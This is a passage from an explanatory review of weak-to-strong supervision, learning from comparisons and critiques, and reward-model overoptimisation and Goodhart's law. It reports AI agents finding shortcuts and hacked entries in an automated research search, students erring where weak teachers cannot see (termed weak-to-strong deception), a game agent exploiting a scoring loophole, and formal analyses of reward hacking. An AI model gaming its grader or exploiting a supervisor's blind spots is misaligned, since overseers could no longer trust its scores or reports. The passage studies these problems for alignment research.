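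In the maths and programming tasks, the agents also found shortcuts that avoided the problem, using neither the teacher's labels nor the student's knowledge. The most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so an agent could judge each solution by whether it gave that answer. Several language models had written the programs, and an agent worked out which programs came from the same model and which groups were more often correct. Other agents ran the code.

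A second test set with different questions, the usual safeguard, did not catch the shortcuts based on patterns in the data, because the second set had the same patterns. The researchers therefore used only the chat task for the main search. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic writes that it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, but disqualification can't remove the advantage of choosing among many legitimate methods by their test scores.

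The transfer results are better evidence, because the agents had developed both methods on chat data. Overfitting to chat questions cannot easily explain a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics. However, someone needed some correct answers both to choose the settings for the new tasks and to discover that the second method was harmful in programming.

A person supervising a more capable model would not be able to measure PGR. EleutherAI drew the same lesson from its own mixed results. A method may work on one task and fail on another, so developers need a signal more reliable than the weak teacher to tell whether it worked. A small set of trusted labels could provide that signal, if people can produce them for the task.

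### What the student has already read

Many of the language tasks resemble questions that people ask and answer online, so the large models had probably seen similar material in pre-training. This would make the correct answers easier for a student to find, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that it may make their results too optimistic. With only five correct examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, their largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after fine-tuning on correct answers.

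In reply, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" points to the AlexNet experiment, in which students that had learned from pictures without labels still beat their teacher. This shows that weak labels can draw out knowledge that the student has never seen written down. But the categories were ordinary objects, visible in the pictures that the student had learned from. The experiment doesn't cover abilities that a future model might gain from reinforcement learning and that appear nowhere in its pre-training data.

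*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 post on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that if weak labels work by steering the student towards the most similar good behaviour in its pre-training data, the student's ceiling should be roughly the best human performance in those data. The post allows that a network's architecture might take it further, but in directions less like human thinking. In the experiments with pre-training checkpoints, students began to beat their teachers only after enough pre-training. This fits the premise that weak labels draw on behaviour in the pre-training data, but it is not evidence about tasks beyond human ability.

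Chess puzzles offer a partial test of whether correct labels on easy problems improve a model's performance on hard ones. The GPT-4 models' earlier training data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, who often missed the best move. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles, to simulate a human teacher who could solve those but not the hard ones. Average accuracy across all puzzles rose, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher the models did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

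### Errors that are easier to imitate

A small model's mistakes may be a poor stand-in for a person's. Language models learn to predict human writing, including the mistakes in it, and have had far less practice predicting the mistakes of a small model. According to the theory of inherited error, a student picks up the mistakes it can reproduce, so it might copy a human teacher's mistakes much more faithfully than a small model's.

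The main experiments can't rule this out. In them, larger students agreed with their teacher's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. If this is because a small model's mistakes are unfamiliar to a large one, larger students' advantage could disappear with human teachers.

To test an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's answer to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct", so that the student could imitate the teacher perfectly by repeating it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss, even though the student's knowledge and the accuracy of the labels had not changed. Real human errors are harder to predict than an answer printed in the question, so the result with human supervisors probably lies between those with and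 without the added answers. One way to narrow this range would be to have people label questions outside their expertise, or to have children supervise current models, which the researchers suggest as future work.

### Mistakes where the teacher cannot see them

A teacher might also fail to notice that a student behaves well only on examples the teacher understands. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, call this weak-to-strong deception. They used a weaker model's labels to train students to pick the more harmless of two responses, and added a conflicting goal. In one version, the loss favoured the harmful response whenever the student already preferred it. In another, they also trained the student on 4,000 examples of helpful responses, since being helpful can conflict with being harmless.

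The deception score is based on the questions that a student got right without the second goal and wrong with it. It is the share of these new mistakes that fall on questions the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't. A model counts as knowing a question if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right answer a probability above 0.75. Such mistakes appeared in almost all experiments, which used models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, and they made up a larger share when the gap between teacher and student was wider. Adding a model of intermediate size between the two helped only somewhat.

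The word "deception" suggests intent, which the experiments do not establish. In the first version, the loss alone can produce much of the pattern. Suppose the teacher gives the harmless response a probability w and the student favours the harmful one. At the strength used in the main experiments, the two parts of the loss together pull the student's probability for the harmless response towards w/1.5. If w is 0.9, this target is 0.6, and the student returns to the harmless response. If w is 0.6, the target is 0.4, and the student stays with the harmful one. The dividing line is w = 0.75, which is also the threshold separating what the teacher knows from what it doesn't. Even a student with no information about what its teacher knows would therefore make its lasting mistakes mostly where the teacher is unsure.

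The trend with size may also have a simpler explanation. When the student is much stronger than its teacher, there are more questions that only the student knows the answer to, so the deception score would rise even if the new mistakes were spread at random.

The mistakes can still be harmful. When a teacher is unsure of an answer, its label has little influence on the student, so another goal can easily override it, and the teacher is also least likely to notice. Yang and colleagues identify a weakness in supervision by confidence-weighted labels, whatever its cause. Showing that a student deliberately exploits this weakness would require evidence that the student represents what its teacher knows and acts on that knowledge.

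### Teachers and students that make the same mistakes

A teacher can correct a student only on questions where they differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this matters. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

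similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions if their mistakes were independent. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full version of the measure uses the models' probabilities instead of their final answers.

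The researchers paired four weak teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks. They measured how similar each teacher and student were before the student's training began. The more similar the two were, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85.

Much of this correlation reflects the difference in accuracy. A teacher that is far more accurate than the untrained student necessarily gives different answers, and the student has more to learn from it. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, and similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation, compared with 72% before the adjustment. The relationship is still statistically significant but modest, and the researchers note that they have not shown it to be causal.

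Their accuracies also suggest that the usual ceiling is too low.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels (the usual ceiling) | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also used everything the teacher knows | 89.2% |

By the usual formula, these averages give a PGR of 3.3/7.1, or about 0.46, but with the higher ceiling it would be 0.33. The weakly taught student was right on 71.9% of the questions where its teacher was wrong and the usual ceiling model was right. It was right on 42.2% of the questions where the teacher was right and the ceiling model was wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute the second figure to knowledge that only the teacher had. Some of it may be chance, because a second copy of the ceiling model, trained on the same correct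 labels in a different order, would also get some of those questions right.

Similarity between teacher and student may become a larger problem as models improve. Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These models were compared with others of similar ability, so the result is consistent with the finding that large students copy few of a small teacher's mistakes. The evidence is weaker for human teachers. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like those of people. If language models follow the same trend, a human teacher would have fewer corrections to offer a more capable student.

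## Learning from a teacher's judgements instead of its answers

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the student trained on the teacher's answers. But a person who can't write a good summary may still be able to tell which of two summaries is better. If the student produces the outputs and the teacher only judges them, the student may be able to learn a task that the teacher does badly.

### What each signal requires of the teacher

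| Signal | What the teacher must be able to do | Example for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Produce a good output | Write the summary |
| Comparison | Tell which of two outputs is better | Prefer the first summary to the second |
| Score | Rate every output on one consistent scale | Give the summary 7 out of 10 |
| Critique | Point to a useful change | "It leaves out the date" |

Teachers often find it easier to compare two answers than to score each one. A teacher who marks more strictly in the afternoon gives inconsistent scores but can still say which of two summaries is better. A teacher can also critique an answer without scoring or ranking it, but the critique only helps a student that can act on it.

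Suppose that a teacher and a student both write good summaries 30% of the time. A student that imitates the teacher perfectly stays at 30%. Now let the student write two summaries of each text, let the teacher choose one, and train the student to write like the chosen ones. Let p be the student's share of good summaries, and a the probability that the teacher chooses correctly when exactly one of the two is good. After one round, the share is

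p² + 2p(1 − p)a = p + (2a − 1) · p(1 − p).

With a = 0.8, it rises from 30% to 43% after one round and to 92% after five, even though the teacher's own writing does not improve. The factor 2a − 1 has the same role as J in noisy rewards, so the student gets worse if a is below one half.

The teacher's ability to tell outputs apart still limits how much the student can improve. Suppose that 1% of the student's summaries are excellent, 29% are good and the rest are poor, and that the teacher can't tell excellent from good. Its choices remove the poor summaries but don't change the ratio of good to excellent, so the student ends up with about 97% good summaries and 3% excellent ones.

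### Inferring a reward from ranked demonstrations

Even poor demonstrations can teach a student to do better if someone ranks them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, usually one under which the demonstrations look nearly optimal. A student that maximises this reward tends to stay near the demonstrator's level. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, instead looked for a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to assign a reward to each moment of a demonstration. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for demonstrations A and B, the model's probability that B ranks higher is

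e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Training looks for the reward that makes the actual rankings most probable. In a racing game, the better demonstrations might include more overtaking. A reward for overtaking would then fit the ranking, and a student that maximises it could overtake more cars than any demonstrator did.

D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, needs no human ranking. It trains a copy of the demonstrator and replaces a growing share of the copy's actions with random ones. It assumes that more random actions mean worse play, so it ranks the resulting play by the share of random actions.

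Both papers took their demonstrations from partly trained game-playing programs. The two methods used different demonstrations, so each method's score should be compared with the best demonstration it used.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
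| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX beat its best demonstration in six of seven games and on two simulated robots. But each figure comes from the best of three training runs, chosen by true score, and a user without the true reward couldn't make that choice. The Q*bert scores are also weak evidence that the methods inferred what the demonstrator wanted. In that game, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, and T-REX found a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained, even though its learned reward predicted the true score poorly.

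T-REX could tolerate some errors in the rankings. When paid workers ranked its demonstrations from videos, they ordered 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and the student still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees improvement. The demonstrator's return (its total reward, with later rewards counting less) must fall short of the best possible return by more than

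d + 2ε/(1 − γ).

Here ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any moment, γ is the number that multiplies a reward's weight for each further step, and d measures how far the student's behaviour is from optimal. With γ = 0.99, the factor 2/(1 − γ) is 200, so a reward error of 0.01 requires a shortfall of at least 2. For comparison, the highest possible return is 100 if rewards are up to 1 per step. A worse demonstrator therefore leaves more room for error in the learned reward.

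*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions the assumptions behind both methods. It argues that added noise may not steadily worsen performance in complex tasks, and that a fixed reward can fail when the student reaches situations absent from the demonstrations. Its own method infers different levels of skill within a mixed set of demonstrations.

### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

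Comparisons also proved useful for language. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it, with a KL penalty, to train a language model.

People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on comparisons between summaries, to human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only imitated the human summaries achieved 43%. A model with 6.7 billion parameters, also trained on comparisons, reached about 65%, even after a correction for its longer summaries.

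The student clearly surpassed the people whose summaries it first imitated, but it may not have surpassed its judges. Those people were Reddit users summarizing their own posts, while the judges were paid workers with detailed instructions, who might have written better summaries. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect as many high-quality demonstrations as comparisons, so they couldn't test which was the better use of the workers' time.

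The reward model also favoured longer summaries more than the human judges did. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. A reward model can therefore add errors to those of its teachers, and these errors matter more the harder a model is optimised against it. The method nevertheless became the standard way to train chatbots.

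### From easy problems to hard ones

Some outputs are too difficult for the teacher even to compare. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether an evaluator trained on easy problems can judge solutions to hard ones. They took a set of competition maths problems with five levels of difficulty and used solutions only for the three easiest levels. Their evaluator predicts whether each step of a solution is correct. It might work on hard problems because the steps of a long solution can also occur in short ones.

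The table shows the percentage of problems solved by models with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Imitating solutions at all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on easy problems with correct answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on all problems with the evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

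The last model did better overall than one trained on solutions at every difficulty level, but most of its improvement came from easy problems. On hard problems, it scored 1.1 percentage points higher than a model trained to imitate easy solutions, a difference of about three of the roughly 260 hard problems in the test.

The evaluator was more useful for choosing among finished solutions. When it weighted the votes among many solutions, its advantage over a plain majority vote was larger on hard problems. In programming, an evaluator trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16 attempts by a 34-billion-parameter model. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7%. On competition problems, the model solved three out of 100 instead of one.

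A separate evaluator isn't always necessary. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training directly on easy examples recovered 70% to 100% of the improvement from training on hard ones. This share may decline when the difference in difficulty is large, and some models may have memorised the answers to the hard examples. Burns and colleagues had found no such benefit on the hardest chess puzzles.

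### Critiques from a weaker model

A written critique can contain more information than a choice between two outputs. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model revised summaries using only 100 human critiques, then learned from the revisions. Evaluators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a weaker model can write useful critiques for a stronger one. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weak model doesn't have to solve the problem itself. For example, it might only suggest checking a boundary case.

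With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, a 14-billion-parameter student's single-attempt accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following precise instructions. In another pair, a critic that solved 40% of 60 competition maths problems helped a student improve from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

Some of these gains may come from having a second try, because no experiment let the student revise without a critique. On the instruction test, the share of tasks with at least one success in 16 attempts rose from 77.8% to 90.8%. When the researchers deliberately selected harmful critiques where they could, the share still reached 88.0%. On the science questions, harmful critiques removed the whole gain, which is better evidence that the content of critiques matters. However, 16 attempts are too many for those questions, because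 each has four possible answers and random guessing would be right at least once 99% of the time.

Jin and colleagues then trained the student to do without the critic. They kept a critique only if it passed a check for relevance and the revised answer was correct. Without seeing the critique, the student learned to match the probabilities it would have produced with it. Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. On 121 science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%.

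The filter makes this less of a test of weak supervision, because it requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct, which the critic was supposed to make unnecessary. A student rewarded directly for correct answers might have improved as well.

### Transferring a change between models

A weak model can also teach through the way its behaviour changes during training. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, first trained a small model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They then compared the small model before and after this training. For each possible next word y in a solution, the difference

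log π_after(y) − log π_before(y)

is positive if training made the word more likely. The larger student writes its own solutions and uses these differences as rewards, with a KL penalty of strength α. In the ideal case, its new probabilities are proportional to

π_student(y) · (π_after(y) / π_before(y))^(1/α).

Suppose there are two possible next steps in a solution. The student gives the better one a probability of 0.7, while training has raised the small model's probability for it from 0.2 to 0.4. If the student imitates the small model, its probability for the better step falls to 0.4. With α = 1, the new method instead multiplies the student's 0.7 for the better step by 0.4/0.2 and its 0.3 for the other step by 0.6/0.8. After rescaling so that the two add up to one, the better step has a probability of 0.86.

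In the experiments, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and its trained teacher with 1.5 billion scored 51.3%. Imitating the teacher lowered the student's score to about 50%, while learning from how training had changed the teacher raised it to 63.1%. The second method also raised the student's score on AIME 2025 from 40.5% to 48.8%, and raised a stronger 4-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 from 72.5% to 77.6%.

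The method also saves computing time. Training the small model took about 160 hours on 32 processors, half as long as training the larger one directly, and the transfer added only four hours on eight processors. But the original reward came from correct answers, so the result doesn't show how to supervise tasks whose answers nobody can check. If that reward had been systematically wrong, the transfer would probably have passed on the same errors.

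The small models' probabilities are also a poor guide to unfamiliar text. When both versions assign low probability to text in the student's solutions, the difference between them can be large but meaningless. In one comparison, training on longer responses moved the student further in the teacher's direction but gave lower accuracy. Feng and colleagues also found that the best KL penalty strength depended on the teacher and student.

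### Is judging easier than doing?

All of these methods except the transfer of a change assume that a teacher can judge or improve outputs it couldn't produce. This is clearly true for some tasks. Finding two factors of 2,021 takes several attempts, but checking that 43 × 47 = 2,021 takes one multiplication. A computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language, however hard the proof was to find, though someone must still check that the proof is of the intended statement.

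Tests do something similar for code, but only for the inputs they cover. Without tests, judging code can require almost as much skill as writing it. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, a model learned much less when a small language model, rather than tests, checked its code, though that result comes from a single run.

Persuasive wrong answers can make judging even harder. Language models used as checkers sometimes accept a wrong maths answer because it opens with a reassuring phrase. If a teacher chooses a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60% of the time, then a = 0.4 in the summaries example. The share of correct answers falls from 30% to about 26% in one round and keeps falling in later rounds.

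Long, open-ended answers have no simple test of correctness. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one model to write short stories and another to plan research experiments. A stronger model acted as the expert in place of a human, so the results measure agreement with that model, not human judgements of quality. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. When each model trained against a grader based on the same model, it recovered only 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for research plans before the expert's scores began to fall, and finding that point still required the expert.

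The graders improved when they learned from the expert's full written assessments. With new assessments collected during training, the story writer recovered about 80% of the possible gain using up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training. The research planner recovered the full gain using ten times fewer. Graders that learned only the expert's numerical scores were much less reliable as training continued.

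## What happens when a proxy reward is optimised

Ye and Benton's story-writing model improved for a while and then got worse, although its grader had not changed. A student trained to fit labels can also get worse late in training, but each kind of error appears in its training data only as often as the teacher makes it. A model trained for reward produces the outputs that its grader scores, and training favours those the grader overrates most.

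Suppose a reward model scores summaries well, except that it gives one in a thousand an undeserved top score. If its scores were used as labels, a student that copied every mistake would be wrong about one summary in a thousand. But if a model writes 1,000 summaries of a text and the highest-scoring one is kept, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and an overrated summary then wins. With 5,000 summaries, the chance is over 99%. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Random scoring errors mostly slow it down, because they don't consistently favour any kind of output.

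Optimising a proxy reward harder exposes errors that are rare at the start. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, whose best-known wording, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control.

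Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of the law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise:

- Regressional: the proxy is the target plus noise, so choosing a high proxy score also chooses favourable noise, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the target over the usual range but not beyond it, as when longer answers are better only up to a point.
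- Causal: the proxy and the target share a cause, so raising the proxy directly does nothing for the target, as when a model pads an answer because informative answers tend to be long.
- Adversarial: someone, possibly the model itself, manipulates the proxy.

### Choosing the best of n

The simplest way to optimise a reward is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the starting model is then log n − (n − 1)/n.

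Let V be the true value of a response and X the reward model's error, so that the proxy score is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. U then has a variance of 2. The highest of 100 standard normal values averages 2.51, so the winner's proxy score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.5. For a given proxy score u, the average true value is

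u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

which here is u/2. The winner's true value therefore averages about 1.8, and the rest of its score is error.

| Responses | KL divergence | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The proxy overstates the gain by a factor of two, but more selection still finds better responses. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that under assumptions like these it can never make the true reward fall.

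### Heavy and light tails

The result changes if very large errors are more common. Suppose the winner has a proxy score of 6. It could be a good response (V = 1) with an error of 5, or an average one (V = 0) with an error of 6. If errors are normally distributed, an error of about 5 is about 245 times as common as one of about 6. The high score is therefore strong evidence of a good response, and higher scores are even stronger evidence.

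Suppose the errors follow a power law, and their frequency falls with the fourth power of their size. An error of 5 is only about twice as common as one of 6, and an error of 99 is only 4% more common than one of 100. The higher the score, the less it indicates about the true value. With enough selection, the highest-scoring response is the one with the largest error, and its true value is on average no better than that of a response picked at random.

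El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove several results about selecting on a proxy whose errors are independent of the target. If the target lies between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, stricter selection stops helping after a certain point but does no harm. If the errors follow a power law instead, the average true value of what is selected rises, then falls back to where it started. If the target also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier, and the proxy becomes more reliable under stricter selection when the target has the heavier tail.

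The same distinction determines whether a KL limit offers any protection. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, another model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. For example, suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ for large x. A model that produces responses with rewards above 10,000 one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. If the extreme rewards are due to error, the true reward hardly changes.

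When the errors in the proxy reward are light-tailed, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain in proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true reward can then grow without bound as the KL penalty weakens, if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it.

The doubtful assumption is that the error is independent of the true value. In one of their examples, the error averages zero for every true value, but only responses with a true value between −1 and 1 have any error. Very high scores come almost entirely from these mediocre responses, so the selected response's true value levels off near 1 no matter how strict the selection is (the paper gives this value as 0). El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance for every true value but a heavier tail for worse responses. Stricter selection then makes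 the average true value fall without limit.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that dependence between the true value and the proxy's error is not always harmful. If they are jointly normal, the average true value keeps rising with the proxy score, provided that value and score are positively correlated before optimisation. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, where worse outputs tend to have larger errors, the true value falls to its minimum as the score rises.

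A simulated recommendation system shows how such errors can arise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang scored 100,000 versions of an algorithm with a proxy that underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape users' stated preferences. The proxy and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards, but found only modest rewards, in text the chat model would almost never write. Samples of this size can't rule out rarer extremes, but they suggest the tails are light. If so, heavy tails don't explain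 why true rewards fall in practice, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimisation carefully in language models. Collecting human judgements at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's responses.

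The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly it is lost. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at a gain of 1.8 when d ≈ 4.5 (a KL divergence of about 20), and the gain falls to zero by a KL divergence of about 148. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

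Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the true reward fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL value that is safe for one method is little guide to what is safe for the other.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves the responses away from those the proxy was trained on. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' suspicion that the errors depend on the true value.

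Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Penalising length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

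### How much optimisation the data support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the true gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the largest KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons.

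Their model has a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each request makes a random share p of these responses suitable. The gain can't exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof combines a limit from the KL divergence with a limit from the data. The starting model's choices don't depend on the rewards, so its expected reward is the mean. Raising that by Δ takes a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²), so a divergence of at most K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). For the second limit, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the request. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so the model can't do better than pick the best of these. The highest of N normal values averages at most σ√(2 log N), and here N is about 2pM.

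Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among √(2M) responses to show that a model can come close to the bound. These comparisons give a complete ranking, so the model can favour higher-ranked responses as far as its KL budget allows.

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the amount of data, each further increase in the bound takes more data than the last. With p = 1, the bound is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the KL budget in step with log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

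The theorem explains a plateau better than a fall. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of each reward given the comparisons. On average, it is right about whichever response the model selects, so optimising harder brings no benefit but does no harm. Trained reward models are not ideal estimates, which could explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 requests. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasing amounts of these data, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with each proxy for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the larger proxies,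 √(log M) fitted slightly but significantly better than log M. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, √(log M) explained about 95% to 96% of the variation.

The peak clearly grows slowly, but ten points per curve are too few to establish the exact form of that growth. The study used no human labels or reinforcement learning, though reweighting the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning gave similar results. Finding the peak also required the gold model in this study.

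*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimisation. The scaling laws weaken this argument for a familiar task where developers can measure the true reward on earlier runs. They help less on a new task because α, β and p are unknown.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

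Ideally, a higher proxy reward would never mean a lower true one. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable and show that it almost never exists. Even a proxy that ranks all outputs correctly can fail the test:

| Output | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

A model that produces A and C equally often averages 1.5 on both rewards. If it switches to always producing B, its proxy reward rises to 2 and its true reward falls to 1.

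A model's average reward is the sum of the rewards for individual outputs, weighted by their probabilities. When all probabilistic models are allowed, these probabilities can vary freely, so some change in them will raise the average proxy reward and lower the average true reward unless the proxy is trivial or the two averages always rise and fall together. An unhackable proxy must therefore either give every model the same reward or rank the models exactly as the true reward does.

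The result is more favourable if the model can behave in only a limited number of ways. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a corrected version of another theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which guarantees that useful unhackable proxies exist for nearly all finite sets of models. In the example, the proxy is unhackable if the model must always produce the same output. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two models, the starting one and the one produced by optimising the proxy. The definition then requires that true reward does not fall if proxy reward rises from the first model to the second.

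In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan likewise compare a trained model with its starting point. They require only that the proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r over the starting model's outputs. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than at the start.

To see what the correlation guarantees, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting model π₀. The proxy P then consists of a part that follows the true reward T and an error E that is uncorrelated with it:

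P = rT + √(1 − r²) · E.

Training changes the average of each by ΔP, ΔT and ΔE. The change in E can't exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y),

and solving for the true reward gives

ΔT ≥ (ΔP − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

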